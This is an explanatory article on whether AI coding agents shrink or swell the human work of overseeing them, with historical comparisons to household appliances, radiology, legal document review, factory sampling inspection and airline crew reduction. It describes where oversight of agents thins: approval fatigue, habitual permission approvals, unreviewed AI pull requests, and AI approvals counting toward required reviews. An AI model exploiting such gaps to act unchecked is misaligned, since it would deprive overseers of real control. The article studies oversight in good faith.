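# Will AI agents shrink or swell the human workload of overseeing them?

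## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and how is the workload measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account. Oversight is the human work that comes with delegating a task to an agent: watching it, answering its questions, approving its requests, checking its output and correcting faults. The oversight workload is the time and effort this takes, and oversight capacity is the amount of agent work that the available people can check properly in a given time. As people delegate more, the workload could shrink because agents take over labour and free human time, or swell because agents produce more than people can check.

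Researchers define oversight differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, includes setting the agent's limits beforehand and planning the task with it, as well as live monitoring and later review. Under the narrower definition, writing an agent's instructions is part of doing the task, and oversight starts when the agent starts. The definition affects how many hours count as oversight, because the developers interviewed planned at length so that they could review less later.

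### One bug fix, from instruction to merge

Suppose a web form crashes when a visitor leaves the date field empty. A developer delegates the repair by describing the fault in an "issue", a ticket in the project's to-do list, and assigning it to a coding agent. On GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code, that agent can be Copilot, and the developer can add guidance about coding style, tests or files to leave alone. Copilot then looks for the cause, changes the code and runs tests in its own temporary environment.

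Developers can watch an agent while it works. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use, a box for redirecting the agent mid-run and a button for stopping it. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents. They gave them small, quick tasks, glanced at the log if at all, and focused on the result. One said that a redirected agent never got back on track, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Longer tasks may need more watching.

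Some agents also stop to ask the user questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. Reading the options and picking one can take from a minute to a few hours, depending on the question.

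Permission requests are more frequent and duller. The agent pauses before it runs a command, and a person approves or rejects it. Claude Code used to do this for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and since August 2026 an automated check has replaced most of them in new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. Copilot's bug fix involves a similar approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that a project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Projects can turn this requirement off.

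Copilot then puts its fix into a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of code changes into the main version of a program, and asks the developer to review it. GitHub's *About pull requests* says the page for each proposal contains a description and discussion, the history of the changes, the results of automated tests, and the "diff", a comparison that marks added and removed lines. In code review, a reviewer, normally someone other than the author, reads the diff and can comment on single lines, ask for changes or approve. Programmers reviewed each other's work this way long before agents existed. Each step leaves a dated record, which is why so much of the evidence about oversight comes from software.

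To check the fix for the crashing form, the developer reads the diff and perhaps tries the form with an empty date. If the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so another reviewer has to approve the fix. One delegated fix can therefore take up two people's time.

If the fix is wrong (say the form no longer crashes but silently fills in today's date), the developer asks Copilot for a change in a comment or edits the code directly. The code then needs a second round of checking, which may be no shorter than the first. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to go through the code again after every repair because the agent might have changed other parts of it. The task ends when the reviewers are satisfied and someone merges the pull request.

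An AI system may do part of this reading too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's reviewing feature count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default. Where a project turns it on, a recorded approval no longer means that a person has read the change.

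### The arithmetic of the workload

The human minutes in such a process add up as follows:

W = N × f × t + C

The oversight workload is W = N × f × t + C, where N is the number of tasks that agents complete, f is the share of those tasks that a person checks, t is the minutes spent per checked task, and C is the time people spend on corrections. The equation is true by definition, so it does not predict the workload, but it shows which quantities can change it. The value of t has to include time spent watching the agent, answering its questions, approving its actions and reading the final output, as well as any second reviewer's time and repeat readings.

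Leaving C aside, if a team's agents complete 100 tasks a week and people check each one for 10 minutes, oversight takes 1,000 minutes a week. If the agents later complete 300 tasks a week and people check half of them for 12 minutes each, oversight takes 300 × 0.5 × 12 = 1,800 minutes. That is 80% more time, even though the team checks a smaller share of the work.

The product f × t is the average checking time per task, including tasks nobody checks. The load falls only if f × t shrinks by a larger factor than N grows. In the example, f × t fell from 10 minutes to 6, but N tripled, so f × t would have had to fall below about 3.3 minutes to save the team any time. At 12 minutes a check, that means checking less than about 28% of the tasks. Lowering f can also raise t. If a team stops checking its easy tasks, the remaining checks take longer on average, which is one plausible reason for the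 rise from 10 minutes to 12.

C, the correction time, can also fall because a team checks less and so finds fewer faults to correct. The number of faults in the accepted work can rise at the same time. Some of those faults will come back later as new bugs, and nobody will record the time spent fixing them as oversight.

### Five readings of "shrink or swell"

Total human hours can fall while oversight hours rise. Suppose the same team used to fix 100 bugs a week by hand, spending an hour on each, and a colleague checked each fix for 10 minutes. That took 7,000 minutes in all. With agents, the team spends five minutes instructing each of 300 tasks and 1,800 minutes overseeing them, for a total of 3,300 minutes. Human labour has dropped by more than half and output has tripled, but oversight has grown from 1,000 minutes to 1,800. People could therefore cite this team as evidence either that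 agents save work or that they create more of it.

Load per reviewer differs from total load because it depends on how many people share the checking. If the team goes from two reviewers to four, each reviewer's weekly checking falls from 500 minutes to 450, although the team's total rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,800.

Measuring the backlog takes reviewers' capacity into account. Suppose reviewers have a combined 20 hours a week and each check takes 12 minutes. They can check 100 tasks a week, so if the team wants 150 checked, the backlog grows by 50 tasks a week while recorded oversight time stays at 20 hours. Because recorded hours cannot exceed the hours reviewers have available, a steady figure for oversight time may hide a growing backlog, hurried checks, or a quiet decision to let more work through unread.

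The strain of oversight may change even when these figures don't. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who confirm one request after another stop paying close attention. They also stress how much an overseer has to keep in mind: the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what it is doing now. An hour of oversight is probably more tiring than an hour of writing code, though both count as 60 minutes in the identity.

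### What the records can show

Researchers mostly work from pull request records. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company. They measured load as the number of pull requests per active reviewer, and coverage, which corresponds to f, as the share of pull requests with at least one human review. They also separated reviews that contain a written comment from silent approvals, in which a human reviewer accepts a change without one. They measured delay as the time from the first human review to the merge or closure of the pull request, and counted active days and activity outside office hours to see whether people were working longer.

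None of these metrics measures t. Reviewers may spend only ten minutes on a pull request that stays open for two days, and someone who approves it without comment may have read it carefully or not at all. Agent logs have the same weakness. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure does not separate time spent instructing the agent from time spent checking its work.

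Even f is hard to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) defines the review rate as the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. Who counts as the author depends on the tool. Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, so that person's own check might count as a review if the definition is read literally. If the agent works under the developer's account, the same check would not count. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a related problem in public GitHub projects. Most AI-generated pull requests there received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that took place, and the humans who took part were often steering an agent rather than judging its work, so a raw count of review activity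 would overstate how much people check.

A fall in f is also ambiguous, because people may have learned which work they can safely leave alone or may have given up. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy supports the first explanation for its own users. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They apparently relied less on approving actions in advance and more on stepping in when something looked wrong. The 97% approval rate for permission requests suggests that users often approved them out of habit, although most of those requests were probably harmless, and the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed.

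The evidence from code review is also mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed. For agents' work, the unreviewed share was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The projects seem to review riskier changes more often. But the unreviewed share for human work was only 8% to 14%, so even agents' bug fixes were merged unreviewed more often than any kind of human change. Judging whether this trust is justified would require knowing how many faults the unreviewed work contains, which review rates don't measure.

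It is also hard to isolate the effect of AI tools, because the people who adopt them first tend to differ from other workers. Several workplace studies, including that of He and colleagues, address this with a staggered difference-in-differences design. The researchers measure how much each worker changes after starting to use the tool, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose use did not change. "Staggered" means that people start at different dates. If an adopter's output rises by 30% and that of comparable colleagues rises by 10%, the estimated effect of the tool is roughly 20 percentage points. This design relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The assumption fails if the keenest workers also changed other habits in the month they adopted it.

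### Two expectations

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* recommends handing the agent simple issues from the backlog so that developers can spend more time on complex or creative work. This reflects the first expectation, which is that as agents take over work and become more reliable, people will need to check a smaller share of the output (f) and will take less time to check it (t), so that f × t falls by more than N rises.

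The same overview also recommends agents for tasks that a team would not otherwise have started because it had too few people. The second expectation starts from these added tasks. When work becomes easier to get done, people ask for more of it, as some households did with laundry once they had washing machines, and every extra piece needs checking. Mitchell and colleagues hold that agents already generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. On this view, growth in N outweighs any saving per task, and the people in charge either work more or check less.

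## Did household machines reduce housework?

Between about 1920 and 1960, gas and electric appliances took over the heaviest parts of washing, cleaning and cooking in most American homes. For decades, many sociologists and historians believed that full-time housewives still did more than 50 hours of housework a week. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) offered the best-known explanation, which she developed in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Researchers later re-examined the evidence and found that housework did fall, though more slowly than the speed of the machines would suggest.

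### Laundry, step by step

To wash clothes by hand, someone carried in water, heated it on a wood or coal stove, scraped soap from a bar, rubbed each piece on a washboard, wrung it out, hung it up and later ironed it with a heavy iron they kept reheating on the stove. A single load could take nine hours to wash and iron.

In *Less Work For Mother?*, a later essay in *Invention & Technology*, Cowan traces what each machine changed. The hand-cranked washers that Sears sold at the end of the 19th century could wash four shirts at once, but the user still had to fill and empty the tub by hand and put every piece through a wringer.

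Electric washers became common in the 1920s. A motor did the rubbing, but the machine could not move from one stage to the next by itself. The housewife had to "stand guard", as Cowan wrote in 1976. She started and stopped the machine, added soap, sometimes attached the drain pipes and fed the clothes through the wringer. The machine saved her more effort than time, and perhaps less effort than people assumed. Studies of energy use during housework found that the hardest part was hauling and lifting the wet wash, which the machine did not do.

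The automatic washer, which Bendix introduced in 1938, let the user load the clothes and walk away, because timers ran the cycles and a fast spin replaced the wringer. It remained too expensive for most families until after the Second World War.

Meanwhile, people were washing more. Men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt went into the wash. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one fresh one. Teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. After no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, families machine-washed clothes at home that they used to send to the dry cleaner. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

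Laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. These dates don't exactly match those for the tenfold increase in laundry, but the figures suggest that the time per pound fell by roughly 90% and that the extra washing took up all the time saved.

### Why the hours stayed up

People came to expect cleaner homes. Families that had beaten their rugs outdoors twice a year cleaned them every week once they had vacuum cleaners, and some did it every day. This was partly because a vacuum cleaner cleaned better than a broom, which stirred up dirt, much of which settled again a foot or two away. But one early home economist measured the energy a student used to clean a carpet and found that a vacuum cleaner took more effort than a hard broom.

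Childcare changed in a similar way. The average housewife of the 1920s had fewer children than her mother, but magazines and doctors urged her to sterilise bottles, weigh the baby every day and isolate any child who was even slightly ill.

Cowan calls the rise in standards likely but unprovable, since few people thought housekeeping habits worth recording. Much of her evidence comes from magazines such as the *Ladies' Home Journal*, whose articles and advertisements show what editors and soap manufacturers wanted middle-class readers to do, and the readers may have done less.

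Families also had more to look after. Many households got a vacuum cleaner when they moved from a small apartment to a small house, or when they got wall-to-wall carpet. Indoor plumbing meant that no one had to haul water, but it added a bathroom that someone had to keep scrupulously clean. Having more to clean is different from having higher standards, because a family with twice as many rugs has more work even if it cleans each one no more often than before.

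At the same time, housewives were losing their helpers. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants in the United States fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. There was one servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. Unmarried daughters and aunts, who had helped without pay, were finding jobs in town. Before the First World War, magazine illustrations of housework often showed the lady of the house supervising servants, but by the end of the 1920s they showed her doing the work herself.

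Finally, households took over some work that businesses had done. By the 1920s nearly every urban neighbourhood had a commercial steam laundry, and the home washer put many of them out of business. And as more housewives learned to drive, grocers, bakers and milkmen stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. In Invention & Technology, Cowan quotes a time-use expert who wrote in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

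Higher standards and greater volume create work, whereas the loss of servants and laundries shifts it from one person to another. Suppose a laundress spent eight hours a week on a family's washing and the wife spent one hour sorting and folding it. With a machine, the wife does everything in five hours. Her time has increased fivefold, but the total has fallen from nine hours to five. A time study that covered only housewives would therefore suggest that the washing machine had created work in this household.

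According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of *More Work for Mother*, the new household conveniences mainly replaced the labour of men, children and servants. In those cases the machines did save labour, but for people other than the housewife.

It is unclear whether household machines caused the decline in servants. Families may have bought appliances because they could no longer find or afford a maid, or let the maid go because they had bought appliances. Cowan thinks both happened and that the two causes can't be separated. If servants were leaving anyway, the fair comparison is with a housewife who had neither a maid nor a machine, and she would have worked far longer hours. The machines could therefore have saved a lot of work even though housewives' hours stayed constant.

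### What the time diaries show

Most of the evidence on hours comes from time diaries, in which people write down what they do over a day or a week. The sociologist Joann Vanek used them in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the article that made the puzzle famous. She compared studies from the 1920s to the 1960s and found that women with paid jobs spent less time on housework than earlier generations of women had, while women without paid jobs spent just as much. Cowan reports that the full-time housewives in Vanek's comparison averaged 53 hours a week across the whole period.

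Cowan also compared farm and town households. In a 1928 study of 288 farm families and 154 town families in Oregon, farm wives did 61 hours of housework a week and town wives did 63.4. Economists at Bryn Mawr College found a wider gap just after the Second World War, with about 60 hours on farms and 80 in large cities. Town homes were more likely to have electricity, so if machines cut the hours, one would expect town wives to have done less housework than farm wives. But this is weak evidence about machines, because farm and town households differed in many other ways. Farm wives, for example, may have had less time for housework because they also worked on the farm.

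Vanek's result is also easy to misread because it covers only full-time housewives, a shrinking group. Cowan puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives and 35 for women with full-time jobs. She says the share of married women in the workforce rose from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980. If we take 55 hours for housewives and treat all the working women as full-time, the average for married women falls from 50 hours to 45, even if neither group's hours change. Women who used the time they saved to take a job also left the group that Vanek compared. Those who stayed at home were probably the ones with the most housework, such as mothers of small children.

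In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey tried to measure housework across the whole population from 1900 to 2005. She linked old diary studies, each of which covered only part of the population, to modern surveys. She estimated that prime-age women's home production fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours a week over the century.

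Average housework time per person rose slightly across the whole population, even though women's hours fell by more than men's rose, because children, who do little housework, made up a smaller share of the population by 2005. Ramey's series supports the view that the machines did not rid society of housework, but it contradicts the view that women's share of it never fell.

Another challenge came from the diaries behind Vanek's figures for the 1920s. The US Department of Agriculture collected week-long diaries from homemakers between 1924 and 1932, and Vanek worked from its published tables. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) analysed many of the original diaries, which had survived in the National Archives, and compared them with later diaries from rural women over a span of 85 years. They found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, which they call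 core housework, partly offset by increases in childcare and shopping.

Gershuny and Harms also asked whether housework declined only because families were smaller and more women did paid work. Using the names and addresses attached to the diaries, they found more than 93% of the women in the 1920 or 1930 census, which gave details of their households. They then used an Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics, such as the number of children, and a part due to people with the same characteristics behaving differently. Most of the change in housework fell into the second part. They attribute this partly to labour-saving technology, although the method cannot separate the effect of a washing machine from that of lower standards of cleanliness.

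The decline since the 1960s is the clearest. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* found that American women aged 19 to 64 spent 12.4 fewer hours a week on cooking, washing up, laundry and general cleaning in 2010 than in 1965. The fall was 6.8 hours for employed women and 16.6 for women without jobs, whose hours had seemed fixed. This evidence casts doubt on Cowan's claim that housewives' hours were still about the same in 1980, unless driving, shopping and childcare made up nearly all the difference.

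Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what the researchers counted. Vanek followed full-time housewives, included childcare and shopping, and stopped in the 1960s, just before the steepest decline. Ramey counted men as well as women and continued to 2005. Gershuny and Harms looked at rural women and separated the chores that machines help with from those they don't. But they directly contradict Vanek on whether housework time had fallen by the 1960s, and on that question the original diaries should count for more than the old summary tables.

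### Germs and jobs

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000), in *Why “More Work for Mother?”*, agrees that the burden of housework fell less after 1880 than one might expect, and may have grown for long periods. He attributes this to people learning how infectious diseases spread. Once women believed that their families' health depended on how much they cleaned, an extra hour of cleaning seemed more valuable than before, so they had good reason to spend any time they saved on it.

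The Wilson Quarterly's *The Housework Monster* summarises his chronology. A broad campaign against dirt began after 1815 and gained momentum between 1830 and 1870. In the 1850s investigators found that contaminated water carried cholera and typhoid. Germ theory took hold after 1865, and by the end of the century researchers were regularly identifying disease-causing organisms. All this happened before electric washers went on sale, so the machines cannot have started the rise in standards, though they made higher standards easier to meet.

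Cowan and Mokyr differ over whether the extra work was worthwhile. Cowan describes an almost fetishistic fear of the "household germ" in the 1920s and hypothesizes that advertisers encouraged it. Their advertisements played on guilt over dirty sinks and underweight babies. Mokyr and Stein, in a related paper, conclude that household decision makers deserve much of the credit for the rise in life expectancy. Both accounts could be right, because housewives with good reason to fear germs were also easy targets for soap advertisers. But if Mokyr is right, many of the hours that seemed wasted on higher standards improved people's health.

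Greenwood, Seshadri and Yörükoğlu (2005), in *Engines of liberation*, modelled where the time saved by household appliances went. In their model, each household combines time with equipment to produce meals and clean clothes, and decides whether to buy the new appliances and whether the wife should take a paid job. As appliances get cheaper, more households buy them, the same chores take fewer hours, and more wives take paid jobs. In their simulations, this accounts for more than half of the rise in married women's employment during the twentieth century. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, especially about how easily machines can replace time spent on housework.

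Data from the 1960s support the same conclusion. University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership* describes research by the economist Steven Lugauer and his co-authors on the period from 1960 to 1970. The share of married women with jobs rose from 33% to 43%, and the share of households with a washer, a dryer and a freezer rose from 11% to 28%. These increases alone do not show which caused the other, since a second wage also helps to pay for a freezer. The researchers therefore used appliance ownership among single women in the same state to estimate the effect of the machines, and concluded that appliances contributed to the rise in married women's employment.

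Cowan is closer to this view than the title of her book suggests. She thinks washing machines and vacuum cleaners made it physically possible for women to do a full day's paid work and then the housework without ruining their health. But she says most women who took jobs needed the money, and she rejects the idea that they took them because their machines had left them with nothing to do.

Household machines therefore did save time. They greatly reduced the time each task took, and women's total hours of housework eventually fell as well. But hours fell slowly for the person who remained responsible for the home, because higher standards, more possessions and work that helpers used to do absorbed much of the saving. The largest recorded declines came after 1965, decades after the first electric washers, when many women had less time for housework and were perhaps more willing to leave some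 of it undone.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, returned to the debate over Vanek's findings because people have similar hopes for AI tools such as ChatGPT, including that they will take over household planning. If the time per piece of laundry can fall by about 90% without reducing the weekly total, then checking each of an agent's pull requests faster will not necessarily shorten the reviewer's day.

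Tending a 1920s washer also resembles approving an agent's commands one at a time. In both cases, the manufacturer later used automation to remove most of the waiting. A person who delegates a task to an agent may save time by leaving someone else to check the result, just as grocers saved money on deliveries when customers began to drive.

A housewife could see at a glance whether a washing machine had cleaned a shirt, and wash it again if it hadn't. Ten times as much laundry meant more folding but hardly any more checking. An agent's bug fix that silently enters today's date in an empty field can look successful until someone reads the code or tests that case. Each additional fix needs its own check, so the history of laundry shows how demand can use up the time a machine saves, but it reveals little about how long checking agents' work will take.

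The housewife's role also changed in the opposite direction from that of a developer who uses agents, who gives up manual work and does more managing. Cowan describes a woman who had managed servants and then became both manager and worker, with less managing to do and more manual labour. The housewife was also unpaid, so a family comparing the price of a washing machine with a laundress's wages could treat her hours as free. An employer pays for its reviewers' time, so it has a reason to limit the work it sends them, provided it notices how long the checking takes.

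Reviewing agents' code is more like disinfecting a sink than washing a shirt. A sink can look clean and still carry bacteria, so a housewife who had learned about germs could not tell by looking when she had scrubbed enough. Reviewers have the same problem with faults that don't show when the program runs. If they discover that agents' work contains more hidden faults than they had assumed, they will have good reason to check it more strictly, and their workload will grow.

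Cowan thinks nursing the sick may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework. A child with measles could need care for a month, and pneumonia might mean six months in bed. Vaccines and antibiotics eliminated most of that work by preventing these illnesses or curing them within days, which no household appliance could have done.

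## What happened to checking and supervision when earlier work was automated?

Jobs in which people inspect a machine's output, or supervise the machine while it runs, are a closer guide to the oversight of AI agents than washing clothes, which involves little checking. New machines gave radiologists far more images to read and lawyers far more computer files. Oversight work shrank in factories, which learned to accept goods after examining only some of them, and at airlines, which learned to fly with two people in the cockpit instead of three.

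### More images for each radiologist

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns them into pictures of thin slices of the body. An MRI scanner makes similar pictures with magnets and radio waves. A radiologist scrolls through the slices, looks for signs of disease and writes a report. As scanners improved, they produced more slices per examination, and doctors also ordered more examinations.

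McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of changes in utilization and technological advancements*, measured radiologists' workload at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In 1999 each staff radiologist had to read 2.9 CT or MRI images per minute of the working day. By 2010 the figure was 16.1, even after adjustment for staffing changes, which cut the time available for each image from about 21 seconds to less than four. The department's yearly total had grown roughly tenfold, to 94 million images, much faster than the number of examinations.

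The calculation assumes an eight-hour day. If the radiologists did keep to eight hours, their timesheets would have shown no change. But the number of images probably overstates the extra effort, because neighbouring slices look alike and a radiologist can scroll through 500 slices of one chest faster than through 500 separate X-rays.

Many hospitals instead measure workload in relative value units, which score how much work each kind of examination normally takes. By this measure, *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that the on-call workload at one hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, while the number of radiologists on call stayed the same. The radiologists read fewer X-rays and many more CT scans, which take longer. The largest increases were in chest scans for blood clots in the lungs and in scans of the spine. Relative value units have the opposite flaw from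 image counts, because a scan scores the same however many images it contains, as *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* points out. British data in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* suggest that this matters, since the number of images per CT examination rose by 49% to 75%, depending on the part of the body, in the three years to 2010.

*Are We Overdoing It?* found that CT and ultrasound examinations nearly doubled between 2010 and 2020 and that the number of radiologists did not keep pace. Hospitals could have kept the load per person steady by hiring more radiologists.

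New technology may keep adding to radiologists' workload. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* classified recently published imaging research by its likely effect on that workload. Of the studies that could directly help patients at an academic hospital, 48.3% would increase it and only 4.5% would reduce it. Studies mainly about AI were more likely than others to increase it, although trials of AI in breast screening have since aimed to reduce it. These figures are forecasts based on published papers, and researchers may find it easier to publish new uses for imaging than reasons to do less of it.

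The comparison with agents is imperfect because radiologists look for disease in the patient, not for mistakes by the scanner, and clearer images may be worth the extra reading.

### Documents in a lawsuit

Before an American civil trial, the two sides exchange relevant documents in a stage called discovery. Lawyers first review the documents to decide which answer the other side's request and which they may withhold, such as confidential messages between a lawyer and a client. Computers greatly increased the number of documents to review. In *Electronic Discovery* (2007), a report from the legal research institute IAALS, the federal magistrate judge James Bredar describes the threat of being asked to find, review and categorise every email, voicemail, spreadsheet and other electronic document that a person has created, sent or received.

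RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, examined 57 legal cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19%, and collection for 8%. Review was the most expensive step because people still read the documents, while software had automated much of the processing. The companies were not a representative sample, and the cost breakdown does not show how fast the volume of documents had grown.

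Reviewers had little hope of reading faster. The most optimistic claims were that a motivated, experienced reviewer could get through 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds. A trained speed reader can skim about 600 words in that time, with roughly 50% comprehension. Software vendors claimed that grouping similar documents, such as the emails in one conversation, could raise the rate to 200 or even 500 an hour. RAND doubted this, because a reviewer can only go that fast by routinely applying one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents. Hiring cheaper reviewers was unlikely to help much either, because the pay of temporary lawyers in the United States had perhaps already reached its lowest level.

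Lawyers' reading of documents was also unreliable. In one experiment that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged 12,000 groups of related documents. One team decided that 23% answered the request, and another decided that 54% did. RAND attributes such disagreement to human error in applying the criteria rather than to ambiguous documents or requests.

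Predictive coding offered lawyers a way to read fewer documents. They classify a sample, and the software uses their decisions to score the rest. The lawyers then check a sample of the scores, and the software adjusts until its scores rarely differ from their judgments. After that, they generally read only the documents the software selects. A 2009 study by Equivio, which sold such software, suggested that this would have saved about 80% of the lawyers' hours on one set of documents. RAND thought review costs could be cut by three-quarters, which would have reduced the total cost of producing documents by about 55%.

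Yet none of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review, and at the end of 2011 RAND could find no publicised example of anyone having done so. Possible reasons included doubts about whether the software could recognise privileged documents or the one email that decides a case. Even if lawyers had adopted it, a fivefold increase in the number of documents would have cancelled out an 80% cut in hours per document.

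### Inspecting 170 parts instead of 1,000

The Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network, needed vast numbers of nearly identical parts. Inspecting every part was expensive, and in the 1920s statisticians and engineers at its research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to inspect fewer.

Walter Shewhart concentrated on the production process rather than the finished parts. His method, which he discusses in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), is to take regular samples, plot the results on a chart and mark the range expected from chance. Suppose 0.45% of the parts a machine makes are normally faulty. A sample of 1,000 will contain an average of 4.5 faulty parts, and chance alone will rarely push the number above ten. If a sample contains 11, something has probably changed, perhaps a tool has worn down, and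 the staff look for the cause. While the results stay within the range, the staff have good reason to expect the same fault rate in the next batch.

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig used probability theory to calculate how little of each batch an inspector could examine and still protect the buyer. They later published ready-made tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941).

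One of their examples involves batches of 1,000 parts from a process with a normal fault rate of 0.45%. The buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the parts are faulty. The inspector examines 170 parts chosen at random. If two or fewer are faulty, the buyer accepts the batch; otherwise, the inspector examines the other 830. Either way, someone repairs or replaces every faulty part the inspector finds.

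At the normal fault rate, 95.8% of batches pass based on the sample alone. In the other 4.2%, the inspector must also check the remaining 830 parts, which adds an average of 0.042 × 830 ≈ 35 parts per batch. The inspector examines 170 + 35 = 205 parts per batch on average, about a fifth of the total.

Other sample sizes would give the buyer the same protection against a batch that is 3% faulty, but they would take more work:

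| Parts in the sample | Faulty parts allowed | Chance of having to inspect the whole batch | Average parts inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | almost 0% | 325 |

With a sample of 75 parts, a single faulty part triggers a full inspection, so the inspector spends a lot of time checking good batches. A sample of 325 almost always avoids this, but the inspector has to check more parts each time.

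The saving lasts only while the fault rate stays low. If it rises to 1%, the plan with 170 parts requires an average of about 370 inspections per batch, and at 3% about 917. Dodge and Romig found that the cost of these extra inspections gave factories a strong reason to control their processes.

Sampling also lets most faulty parts through. At the normal fault rate, a batch contains 4.5 faulty parts on average, and about 3.6 of them reach the buyer. The buyer relies mainly on the factory to make few faulty parts, and on the sample to show when the fault rate has risen.

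Dodge and Romig intended their sampling tables for similar parts, ideally made continuously in large quantities, and for faults that an inspector can find with a nondestructive pass-or-fail test. They assumed in their calculations that the sample is random and that the inspector never overlooks a fault. They also warned that sampling may be unsuitable for a characteristic vital to the product if it is feasible to check every part.

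They reported important reductions in cost but didn't count inspectors before and after, so the fall to a fifth is a calculation for one example, not a measured saving. The spread of the method is better documented. Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, had been using such tables since the 1920s. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to assure the quality of supplies in the Second World War then gave acceptance sampling a large boost, and the wartime plans evolved into a military standard.

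### From three crew members to two

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and other systems, often from a separate panel at the side of the cockpit. From 1948 an American rule required one on every transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and that year it approved the DC-9, a twin-engined jet, for two pilots. Its designers had simplified the systems and put all the flight controls within reach of both pilots and the indicators within their view. The DC-9 never had a flight engineer, and the job disappeared as airlines replaced aircraft designed for three people with types designed for two.

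Pilots' and flight engineers' unions fought the change. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but United Airlines had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at a smaller airline, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company removed the third crew member. Boeing designed two cockpits for its 767, FlightGlobal reports, in case unions or regulators insisted on three.

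In 1981 President Reagan appointed three experts to decide whether the newest jets were safe with two pilots. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded that they were. Aircraft with two-person crews already made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures in the United States, and had made over 19 million departures in more than 14 years. The task force called the safety records of the two crew sizes "statistically indistinguishable".

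The accident rates behind this conclusion favor different crew sizes depending on whether they are calculated per departure or per flight hour. Between 1971 and 1980, two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures, compared with 1.73 for three-person crews. Per million flight hours, two-person crews had the higher rate, at 1.58 compared with 0.96. McLucas and colleagues preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports, and aircraft with two pilots tended to fly shorter routes and so took off and landed more often per hour. Neither difference was statistically significant. There were only 74 crew-related accidents in the ten years, spread over aircraft that differed in size and routes, so the data could not have shown a small benefit from the third person.

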